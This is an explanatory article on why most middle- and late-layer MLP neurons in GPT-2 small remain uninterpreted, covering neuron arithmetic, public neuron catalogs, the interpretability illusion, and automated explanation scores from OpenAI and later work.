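# Uninterpreted middle- and late-layer MLP neurons in GPT-2 small

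## The model and its MLP neurons

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is far smaller than current models, but anyone can download it and inspect every parameter, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page shows about ten million downloads in one month. Nearly half of its parameters belong to MLP neurons, 36,864 simple units spread evenly over 12 layers. Each neuron's arithmetic can be written in one line, but for most of the neurons after the first few layers, researchers have no accepted account of what they respond to or what they do.

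### From text to prediction

The model was trained only to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave it a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, which is the most text a prediction can draw on. They trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At every position in that text, the model assigned a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and training adjusted its parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

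GPT-2 small represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position in the text. This vector starts the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to twice. First, the attention block moves information between positions by taking a weighted mix of what is in the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adding the result to the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is just the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for each of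 the 50,257 tokens, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The layers are numbered 0 to 11. Below, "early" means layers 0–2, "middle" means layers 3–8 and "late" means layers 9–11. These cut-offs are for convenience. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) divides a language model's work into four stages by depth, but cautions that the stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries.

### One neuron in numbers

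Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP block in a standard form:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after normalization, which rescales it to a standard size. $W_{\text{in}}$ is a 3,072 × 768 matrix of weights, $W_{\text{out}}$ is a 768 × 3,072 matrix of weights, and the two $b$ terms are constants called biases. GELU acts on each number separately and is defined as $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. In between, its output dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.17.

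Each neuron has 768 input weights (a row of $W_{\text{in}}$), one bias and 768 output weights (a column of $W_{\text{out}}$), for a total of 1,537 parameters. Its activation on a token is $a = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$, and it adds $a \times w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The input weights and bias determine when the neuron fires and the output weights determine what it writes, but the formula doesn't require the two to be related.

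For example, a made-up neuron in a model whose residual stream has 4 numbers instead of 768 might have input weights (0.8, −0.4, 1.1, 0.3), bias −1.2 and output weights (0.5, 0, −1, 0.2). If the input on some token is (1, −0.5, 2, 0), the weighted sum is 0.8 + 0.2 + 2.2 + 0 = 3.2. Adding the bias gives 2.0, and GELU(2.0) ≈ 1.95. The neuron fires and adds 1.95 × (0.5, 0, −1, 0.2) ≈ (0.98, 0, −1.95, 0.39) to the stream. If the input on another token is (−0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), the weighted sum is only 0.05. Adding the bias gives −1.15, and GELU(−1.15) ≈ −0.14, so the neuron is nearly inactive and adds only −0.14 times its output weights to the stream.

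For each token, the MLP block's output is the sum of the vectors contributed by all 3,072 neurons in the layer, plus $b_{\text{out}}$. The model's 12 layers have 36,864 MLP neurons in total. The middle and late layers, 3 to 11, contain 27,648 of them, or three quarters.

Researchers understand the early layers better partly because the input there is still close to raw text. GPT-2's starting vector depends only on a token's identity and position, so researchers can analyse the first layer from its weights alone (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025). A neuron in layer 6, by contrast, receives input from a residual stream that 18,432 earlier neurons have already added to. The work of the early layers is also easier to describe, since they join word pieces into words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the start of that process in twelve models to a few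 attention heads that pass along a weak signal from the preceding token and an MLP that combines that signal with the current token. Still, in *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recall that they had made almost no progress on even the first MLP layer of any model until they tried a different activation function.

### Why single neurons looked promising

A vector of 768 numbers does not come with labels. In theory there is nothing special about, say, the 17th number in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get exactly the same predictions. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues (2021), the stream has no privileged basis. (Practice is a little messier. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examines why the stream's coordinates do turn out to have some special significance, and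 provisionally blames Adam, the training algorithm, which normalizes each coordinate separately.)

MLP activations are different because GELU acts on each neuron's value separately. Suppose two neurons have values of 2 and −2 before GELU, which turns them into about 1.95 and −0.05. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 2.83 and 0, and applying GELU and then rotating back gives about 2.00 and −2.00. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes, and in the model those axes are the individual neurons. If one neuron alone tracks some property of the text, GELU can pass or block that property without affecting any other. Elhage and colleagues (2022) say this makes it plausible that meaningful properties line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

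The 2021 paper gave other grounds for optimism. An MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the neurons by staying in the stream, so there should be less pressure to pack several things into one neuron. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found neurons much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads. The exception was neurons about 5% of the way through a model (layer 0 in a 12-layer model), which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

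Many of the other neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, which Elhage and colleagues repeat, is a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. The usual explanation for the observed polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, a guess that a network represents more features (properties of its input, such as "this is a year") than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A baffling neuron may also be monosemantic and track a property that nobody has thought to look for.

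### Which GPT-2

Much of the evidence about "GPT-2 neurons" comes from a model other than GPT-2 small. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* offers explanations for "all 307,200 neurons in GPT‑2". Only GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, has that many, with 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers.

The research center Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture and five with GPT-2 medium's, each from a different random start and for 400,000 steps. OpenAI never released WebText, so the team used a public dataset, OpenWebText. The team also changed the arithmetic of the attention blocks after several runs crashed, and warned that some of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws."

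| Model | Trained by | Training text | Layers | Stream width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | WebText | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Retrained copies of GPT-2 small (five) | Stanford | OpenWebText | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 each |
| Retrained copies of GPT-2 Medium (five) | Stanford | OpenWebText | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 each |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | WebText | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

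The copies started from different random weights, so neuron 500 of layer 6 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 500 of layer 6 in another copy or in OpenAI's model. A finding about a numbered neuron therefore applies only to the model it came from.

Sources give different parameter counts for GPT-2 small, though the architecture is the same. Radford and colleagues report 117 million, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million in its code repository. Gurnee and colleagues list 160 million. The model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, and counting it twice gives roughly that total.

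### What counts as interpreting a neuron

One standard for interpreting a neuron is a description that predicts when it fires, on new text as well as old, with few misses and few false alarms. Another is an account of which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, or which later parts of the model its output affects. The most demanding is a tested causal role, where someone changes the activation and the model's behavior changes as the account predicts. An interpretation can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

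OpenAI gives the simple example of a neuron that activates on periods. Even a perfect description of when it activates would leave open whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a running count of sentences.

A description of when a neuron fires can suggest the opposite of its effect on the output. In a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons whose output weights lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token is from that group. Someone who saw only that a neuron fires just before years would probably guess that it predicts them.

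A neuron's output can also be clearer than its trigger. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of the same model has unusually large weights, yet it barely changes the ranking of tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues forced its activation to high values, the final normalization step shrank all the logits together, which spread out the probabilities and made the prediction less confident. They found the neuron by looking for unusual weights rather than by studying what text activates it, so their experiment supports a description of its effect on the output, but they don't describe when it fires. Holding a neuron at an artificial value also does not establish how the model uses it in normal operation, and in some cases a higher activation made the prediction more confident.

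Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons both as descriptions of when the neurons fire and as accounts of their causal role. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations, written by GPT-4, had scored among the best in OpenAI's project. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases the neuron fired on. For the causal test, they swapped activations between prompts. For example, if certain neurons carry the year, then setting them to their values from "The year after 2000 is" while the model processes "The year after 2023 is" should make it answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than neurons chosen at random, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron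 was enough.

A neuron can fail this kind of causal test because its description is wrong or because hundreds of other neurons do the same job. In the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues saw causal effects only when they swapped neurons across several consecutive layers at once.

### Why a complete account needs all the neurons

Some questions about language models do not involve neurons. For example, Elhage and colleagues (2021) worked out how small models without MLP blocks use attention alone to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Complete reverse engineering means translating the whole model into something a person could read, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. It cannot leave out the MLP blocks, because they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (in GPT-2 small, 57 million of the 85 million outside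 the embeddings). Attention heads after layer 0 also take the MLP blocks' output as part of their input, so the remaining third cannot be fully understood separately.

There is no obvious way to understand the MLP layers without interpreting their activations. Elhage and colleagues (2022) compare parameters to the lines of a compiled program and activations to its variables, since a line makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables represent. In an attention-only model, one can eliminate the intermediate variables by multiplying the matrices together, but the GELU nonlinearity prevents this in MLP layers. Each block's output is also a sum over 3,072 neurons, so if only a few hundred are explained, the contribution of the rest can't be assumed to be small. Even a neuron that is inactive on nearly all text may determine the prediction on the remaining text.

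Researchers may not need to explain the neurons one at a time. Huang and colleagues doubt that the single neuron is the right unit of analysis, and later work has turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite the activations as a larger set of features. An explanation in any unit must still account for what the 36,864 neurons compute together.

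## Browsing neurons by their strongest activations

Most attempts to interpret a neuron start with the text that makes it fire hardest. A neuron's activation is one number per token, so a program can rank every token in a large body of text by how strongly the neuron responds to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Keep the passages with the highest activations, usually 10 to 20 of them, counting each passage once, at its peak.
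3. Display the passages with each token shaded by the neuron's activation there.
4. Look for something that the strongly shaded tokens, or the words before them, have in common.

The first three steps are automatic, and one run covers every neuron in the model, but the fourth takes judgment. If the top passages are all reports of football matches, the neuron might respond to football, to any sport, to scores, or to a phrase that football reporters often use. A careful reader writes new sentences that separate these guesses and checks which sentences make the neuron fire. Words after the peak can be ruled out, so if a neuron peaks on the word before "Paris," the word "Paris" can't be the cause.

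### Three public catalogs

In 2022, Neel Nanda published Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of language models, including GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 models. Each page shows the 20 passages that activated the neuron most strongly, which for the GPT-2 models come from OpenWebText. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) credit Neuroscope as the main inspiration for their own catalog but note that it offers little besides the passages and isn't kept up to date with newer models. The lack of newer models matters less for GPT-2 small, which hasn't changed since 2019.

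In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls creating Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, the only model it covered at first, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. About half of the original passages came from OpenWebText. Each neuron's page can show the passages that activate it most strongly, plots, written explanations labeled with who or what wrote them, users' comments, and a box for testing other text.

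Lin soon turned the site into a game. Players saw the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, then voted for an existing explanation or wrote a better one. The game began with neurons in layer 6, and players submitted more than 10,000 explanations before Lin closed it in early 2024. The site then moved to sparse autoencoders, as *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains, and most of its newer material is about their features. The neuron pages are still up, and visitors can request new machine-written explanations. For neuron 0 of layer 0, Neuronpedia now lists an explanation by GPT-5 about a particular NBA player and repeated numerals. It also lists an older one by GPT-4 Turbo about personal names or locations.

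OpenAI's neuron viewer has more than one version, so it is easy to look up the wrong model. The explanations OpenAI released in 2023 are for GPT-2 XL. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability*, a summary of the accompanying code repository, also lists public data for GPT-2 small and mentions a bug in the GELU code. A later viewer came with Transformer Debugger, a set of tools OpenAI released in 2024 mainly for GPT-2 small. According to Gerstner and Schütze, this viewer shows passages from several ranges of activation, from the top 0.1% down to the bottom 50%. It also gives a tentative explanation by GPT-4, the tokens that best match the neuron's input and output weights, and a list of related neurons. It is the most useful of the three catalogs for questions that can't be answered from the strongest passages alone.

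### Neuron 437 and some easier cases

Explanations of the same neuron can differ widely. Neuron 437 of layer 6, for example, has four on Neuronpedia, three by users and one by GPT-4 Turbo, and they imply different activations on almost any text. The table applies each explanation to a made-up sentence, "My neighbor, a retired pilot, paid $40 for it."

| Explanation of neuron 437 | Written by | Where the neuron should fire in the sentence |
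|---|---|---|
| Texts about news, history, science or gaming, especially strings of unconnected keywords with no punctuation | A user | Probably nowhere |
| Words containing dashes and currency symbols | GPT-4 Turbo | On "$" |
| Punctuation and words that come before an appositive (a phrase that renames the noun before it, like "a retired pilot") | A user | On "neighbor" and the comma after it |
| All tokens | A user | Everywhere |

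Some of the four explanations may describe parts of the same pattern. A neuron that fires throughout lists of keywords would seem to fire on all tokens to someone who saw only such lists. But a preference for text without punctuation is hard to reconcile with a preference for commas, and the page has no score for any of the explanations. The neuron also appears on a user's list of "polysemantic or mysterious neurons." That label covers two different cases, since a polysemantic neuron has several visible patterns and a mysterious one may have none.

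Neuron 2478 of layer 6 is easier to interpret. One Neuronpedia user described it as responding to games and recreational activities. Another listed examples that mostly fit that description, such as basketball, poker, tennis and chess, but also included "netbook" and "C++." GPT-4 Turbo's explanation omits the theme and describes numbers, punctuation and academic words.

Neuron 82, also in layer 6, seems to activate on particular phrases more than on a topic. Neuronpedia users listed "no one," "as if," "similar to" and "as would be expected," which share no obvious meaning. GPT-4 Turbo's explanation refers to words for "the presence or occurrence of something," a description broad enough to cover much of English.

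For neuron 9 of layer 4, Neuronpedia gives only one explanation, words related to closeness and proximity. For neuron 2440 of layer 10, the only explanation is the word "the" and the punctuation associated with it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both explanations, neither has been scored, and no user has added a competing one. Both are clear and may be right, but neuron 437 would look just as clear if its page had only the line about dashes and currency symbols.

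How GPT-2 splits words into tokens can also create a false theme. GPT-4 described neuron 281 of layer 6 as responding to female pronouns because the neuron fires on the token "she." According to the notes for Neuronpedia's scoring code, the neuron fires on that token only when it is part of the word "shelled."

### The interpretability illusion

A theme can also be consistent in one body of text and disappear in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a Google language model that turns text into vectors. They ran about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels through the model. For each unit they studied, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

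In the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who used only one of these sources would have found consistent examples and been confident in their explanation of the unit.

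Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read sets of ten sentences without telling them whether BERT's activations or chance had selected each set. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual units, against 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources of sentences, and random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units, gave patterns in 82% of cases. A shared theme in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

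Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each source covers only a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier given BERT's vectors could tell the four sources apart with high accuracy. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be close together and therefore alike. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One reader reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

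Some units may still have stable meanings. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation for 27% of the unit–word pairs tested. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four sources, but that is far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

The BERT numbers don't carry over directly to GPT-2 small. The BERT "neurons" were coordinates of a 768-number vector from the final layer, not MLP neurons, so the argument that GELU makes individual neurons special doesn't apply to them. This makes it less surprising that random directions did equally well. The catalogs of GPT-2 small also use web text much like its training data, which is broader than a collection of Quora questions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a diverse corpus makes the illusion less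 likely, especially for neurons tied to predicting one token. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

The same thing could happen to an MLP neuron that responds to several things with different strengths. Such a neuron might reach an activation of 8 on song titles, 6 on dates and 4 on pockets. In a corpus with plenty of all three, the top 20 passages would all contain song titles. If the corpus had no song titles, the neuron would look like a date neuron, and if it had no dates either, it would look like a pocket neuron. A broader corpus would make the song interpretation more stable without revealing the other two responses.

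### What the top passages leave out

The strongest passages are a tiny sample. For their own catalog, Gerstner and Schütze ran a model on more than 20 million tokens and kept 16 passages for each list, fewer than one per million tokens. A neuron could behave consistently at its strongest activations and quite differently on the rest of the text where it is active.

A neuron's clearest pattern may not appear in its strongest activations, either. Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a newer model in which each neuron multiplies two numbers to get its activation. When both numbers were positive, the activations were strongest, but the passages had no obvious theme. When both were negative, the activations were weaker but still positive, and the next word was often "again" or could plausibly have been. A list of only the top passages would have missed this pattern.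 GPT-2 small's neurons lack the second number, so they can't produce a positive activation by multiplying two negatives, but their strongest activations still may not be the easiest to interpret.

One remedy is to sample below the maximum. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes doing this for every neuron in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 texts from OpenWebText. For each neuron, it kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest activation, rather than the 100 strongest. A program then grouped similar examples, and a public interface shows the groups. For the imaginary neuron above, this would reveal the dates but not the pockets, since 6 is exactly 75% of 8.

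Finding several groups among a neuron's strongest activations doesn't prove that it is polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates neurons that respond to related things, such as knives, forks and spoons, from neurons that respond to unrelated ones, such as dice and poetry. It calls the first kind "faceted" and describes the distinction as subjective. Neuron 2478, for example, responds to basketball, chess and C++. The first two are games, but whether C++ belongs with them depends on how broadly one defines recreation.

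Lists of the highest activations also leave out negative values. In GPT-2 small, these can't fall below about −0.17, so a negative activation adds far less to the residual stream than a strong positive one. But a neuron with an activation of −0.1 on most tokens still makes a small contribution at most positions, and its top passages don't show this. The omission matters more in models like OLMo-7B, where negative activations can be large. On 67.7% of tokens, the "again" neuron had the kind of negative activation that can be large.

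The passages also don't show what a neuron does once it fires, so they could mislead a reader about the year-suppressing neurons in a retrained copy of GPT-2 Medium. Two neurons with nearly identical top passages could add quite different vectors to the residual stream.

### Labeling the layers by hand

One person spending ten minutes on each of the 27,648 neurons in the middle and late layers would need about 4,600 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work. Adding a second reader for every neuron, as in the BERT study, would double the total time. OpenAI cited the difficulty of scaling up manual inspection as a reason to have GPT-4 write explanations instead.

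Four people could read every neuron once in about seven months, so labor alone doesn't explain why most of these neurons lack an accepted interpretation. More time may not help with the hard ones. One Neuronpedia comment reads "this neuron is a polysemantic mess", and another user was "stumped" by something that reacted to periods but showed no pattern in the surrounding text. A person can read 20 short passages and write down a guess in ten minutes, but testing the guess on new text, looking at weaker activations and checking the neuron's effect on the output would take much longer.

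Nobody appears to have systematically labeled the neurons in these layers by hand. Neuronpedia's game produced the largest public collection of human explanations, but players started with layer 6 and could skip any neuron they found too difficult. Lin reports that half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. Because players could resubmit an explanation to improve its score, that figure doesn't measure how often a person would succeed on a randomly chosen neuron.

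The closest thing to a random sample is in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), where graduate students in language processing examined 10 randomly chosen neurons from each layer of a GPT-2 model with GPT-2 small's dimensions. Of these 120 neurons, 90 were in the middle and late layers, or about one in 300 of the neurons there. But the students looked for patterns in the 30 tokens that each neuron's output weights promoted most, so their labels describe the neurons' effect on the output, not the text that activates them.

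## Automated explanations and their scores

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4, then its strongest model, write a short explanation of what each MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. The explanation score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. Most scores were low, but a low score has several possible causes, some unrelated to the neuron.

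### From explanation to score

GPT-4 used the same kind of evidence a human reader would. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2 XL's training text through the model, then showed GPT-4 the five that activated the neuron most strongly.

GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list of tokens, each with a whole number from 0 to 10. A 10 is the highest activation observed for the neuron, and negative activations become 0. *大语言模型的解释*, a Chinese-language summary that reproduces parts of OpenAI's paper, includes one of the worked examples from the prompt. The example's highest number is 7, on "ness" in "togetherness," and the researchers' explanation is "phrases related to community."

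GPT-4 then simulated the neuron. It saw the explanation and some new text, but not the real activations, and predicted the neuron's activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI averaged GPT-4's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. If GPT-4 gave 8 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, the simulated activation was 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

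The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$ over all the tokens in the test text:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A perfect match gives 1, and an explanation unrelated to the neuron gives about 0.

For example, suppose the explanation is "words about bad weather", the test text has six tokens, and the real activations average 4 while the simulated ones average 3.

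| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation | Real minus 4 | Simulated minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| storm | 7 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| brought | 0 | 0 | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| heavy | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| rain | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 0 | 4 | −3 | −12 |

The products add up to 50. The squares of the fourth column add up to 82 and those of the fifth to 78, so the score is 50 / √(82 × 78) ≈ 0.63. Nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from "Tuesday." If the neuron had stayed at 0 on that token, the score would have been 0.99. Doubling every simulated activation would not change the score, because a correlation depends only on the pattern of highs and lows.

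Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the predictions capture after the best rescaling. At a score of 0.8, the predictions capture 64% of the variation, and at 0.15 they capture about 2%.

An explanation's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI addressed this by combining five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that scores on such a mix were more encouraging than those on random text.

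OpenAI also checked whether the simulated activations could stand in for the real ones. While GPT-2 XL was running, it replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated values and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

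where $D_{\text{simulated}}$ is the average change caused by the simulated activations and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average change caused by holding the neuron at its mean activation. The score is 1 if the replacement makes no difference and 0 if it does no better than the mean.

The test took too much computation to use widely, so OpenAI relied on correlation for most of its results. But even explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.3 on random text and 0.6 on the mix, according to *大语言模型的解释*.

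### Scores in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, or about 0.3% of the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%, and neither source explains the difference. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to 0.

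Scores also tended to be lower in later layers. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. Layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model, had an average score of 0.147, already slightly below the model's average. OpenAI found that its method did worse on larger models and suggested that their later layers might be harder to explain.

OpenAI called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting." Its researchers found some of the more interesting ones by comparing each neuron with a lookup table of its average activation on each token. If the table predicts a neuron badly, the neuron probably depends on the preceding tokens as well as the current one. OpenAI mentions a neuron for similes and another for breaks in a pattern.

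OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, which were better than GPT-4's. GPT-4's explanations improved with revision, in which GPT-4 proposed text that might contradict an explanation, received the neuron's responses to that text, and rewrote the explanation to fit. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of either improvement, and it still says that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

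### What exists for GPT-2 small

None of these numbers are for GPT-2 small. OpenAI released neuron activations and explanations for it, but SourcePulse notes that the method differed from the one used for GPT-2 XL, which makes the results hard to compare. The GELU bug also caused small errors in the activations for the GPT-2 models.

There appear to be no published explanation scores by layer for GPT-2 small, so it is unknown whether its late layers score worse than its early ones, or what share of its neurons would reach 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the model under study gets larger, so GPT-2 small might well score better than GPT-2 XL, but that trend can't tell us its actual scores. Layers with the same number aren't comparable across the two models either, since layer 10 is near the end of GPT-2 small and near the beginning of GPT-2 XL.

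Neuronpedia uses OpenAI's method on GPT-2 small. Its page on the method, *oai_token-act-pair*, credits Lin with adapting the code to newer models and longer texts. But many explanations have no score. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's unscored explanation for neuron 2771 of layer 0 reads "no specific pattern or word that causes activation in Neuron 4." The 4 is probably left over from the prompt, which numbers its examples.

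The scores from Neuronpedia's game can't fill the gap either, because players chose which neurons to explain.

### Errors in the best explanations

An explanation can also be badly wrong and still get a high score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001." Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. Because the neuron doesn't fire on "2001," the token would have to appear in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

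Their own test of the best explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons avoided this problem by looking for mistakes. For each explanation, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that should make the neuron fire and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that did make the neuron fire and checked whether the explanation covered them. One neuron explained as "four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and another explained as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

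The overall F1 score was 0.56, where F1 combines the two error rates and 1 is perfect. Explanations with higher explanation scores did no better on F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but this is limited evidence because every explanation in the sample had scored at least 0.8, which left little variation. The test also counts any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation could fit all of a neuron's strong activations and still do badly because of the faint ones.

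Huang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the activations of neurons with similar explanations. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the same kind of classifier trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons, so selecting neurons by their explanations added only 0.04.

In Huang and colleagues' causal test, neurons chosen by their explanations mostly did no better than random ones. The researchers also chose neurons directly by their activations, picking those that were high on the relevant words and low on others. Swapping these neurons had a much larger effect on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital, so GPT-2 XL did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by explanation mostly missed them. Only explanations about numbers beat random choice, and they still did far worse than choosing by activations.

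Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to." One explanation reads "mentions of pizza and related food items," which might mean Italian food, pizza toppings or both. If the neuron fires on "lasagna," one reader could count that as evidence for the explanation and another as evidence against it.

### Better prompts and trained explainers

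Lee and colleagues thought OpenAI's prompt was part of the problem. Putting a number after every token makes text hard to read and takes about 2,338 tokens per neuron. They tried four other formats. The best one overall showed the ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and took only 959 tokens.

For random neurons in GPT-2 XL, a clearer prompt raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.096 to 0.125, which brought it up to GPT-4's level. GPT-4's own score went from 0.121 to 0.124, a change within the margin of error. The simulator in all of these tests was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because GPT-4's interface didn't provide the probabilities the method needs.

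Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, trained one model to write descriptions of neurons and another, the simulator, to predict activations from those descriptions. They studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. GPT-4o mini first wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and they used the simulator, a small Llama model, to pick the best ones. They then trained GPT-4o mini on the selected descriptions, had it write 25 descriptions for every neuron in the model, and kept the best one for each neuron.

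On 100 random neurons, the machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, while a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was the most consistent scorer of four candidates and could revise a description after seeing its score. Training the simulator on machine-written descriptions might have raised their scores, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. Both averages fell by more than 0.2, but the machine-written descriptions still scored slightly higher.

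| Neurons | Explanations written by | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, all neurons (OpenAI) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, random sample (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4 with OpenAI's prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100 random neurons (Choi and colleagues) | Trained GPT-4o mini, best of 25 | Trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.61 |
| The same 100 | Human expert | Trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.55 |
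| The same 100 | Trained GPT-4o mini, best of 25 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.38 |
| The same 100 | Human expert | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.34 |

The rise from 0.15 to 0.61 does not show a fourfold improvement in explaining neurons, because the model under study, the explainer, the simulator and the test text all changed. Choi and colleagues' test text had 20 top excerpts for every 5 random ones.

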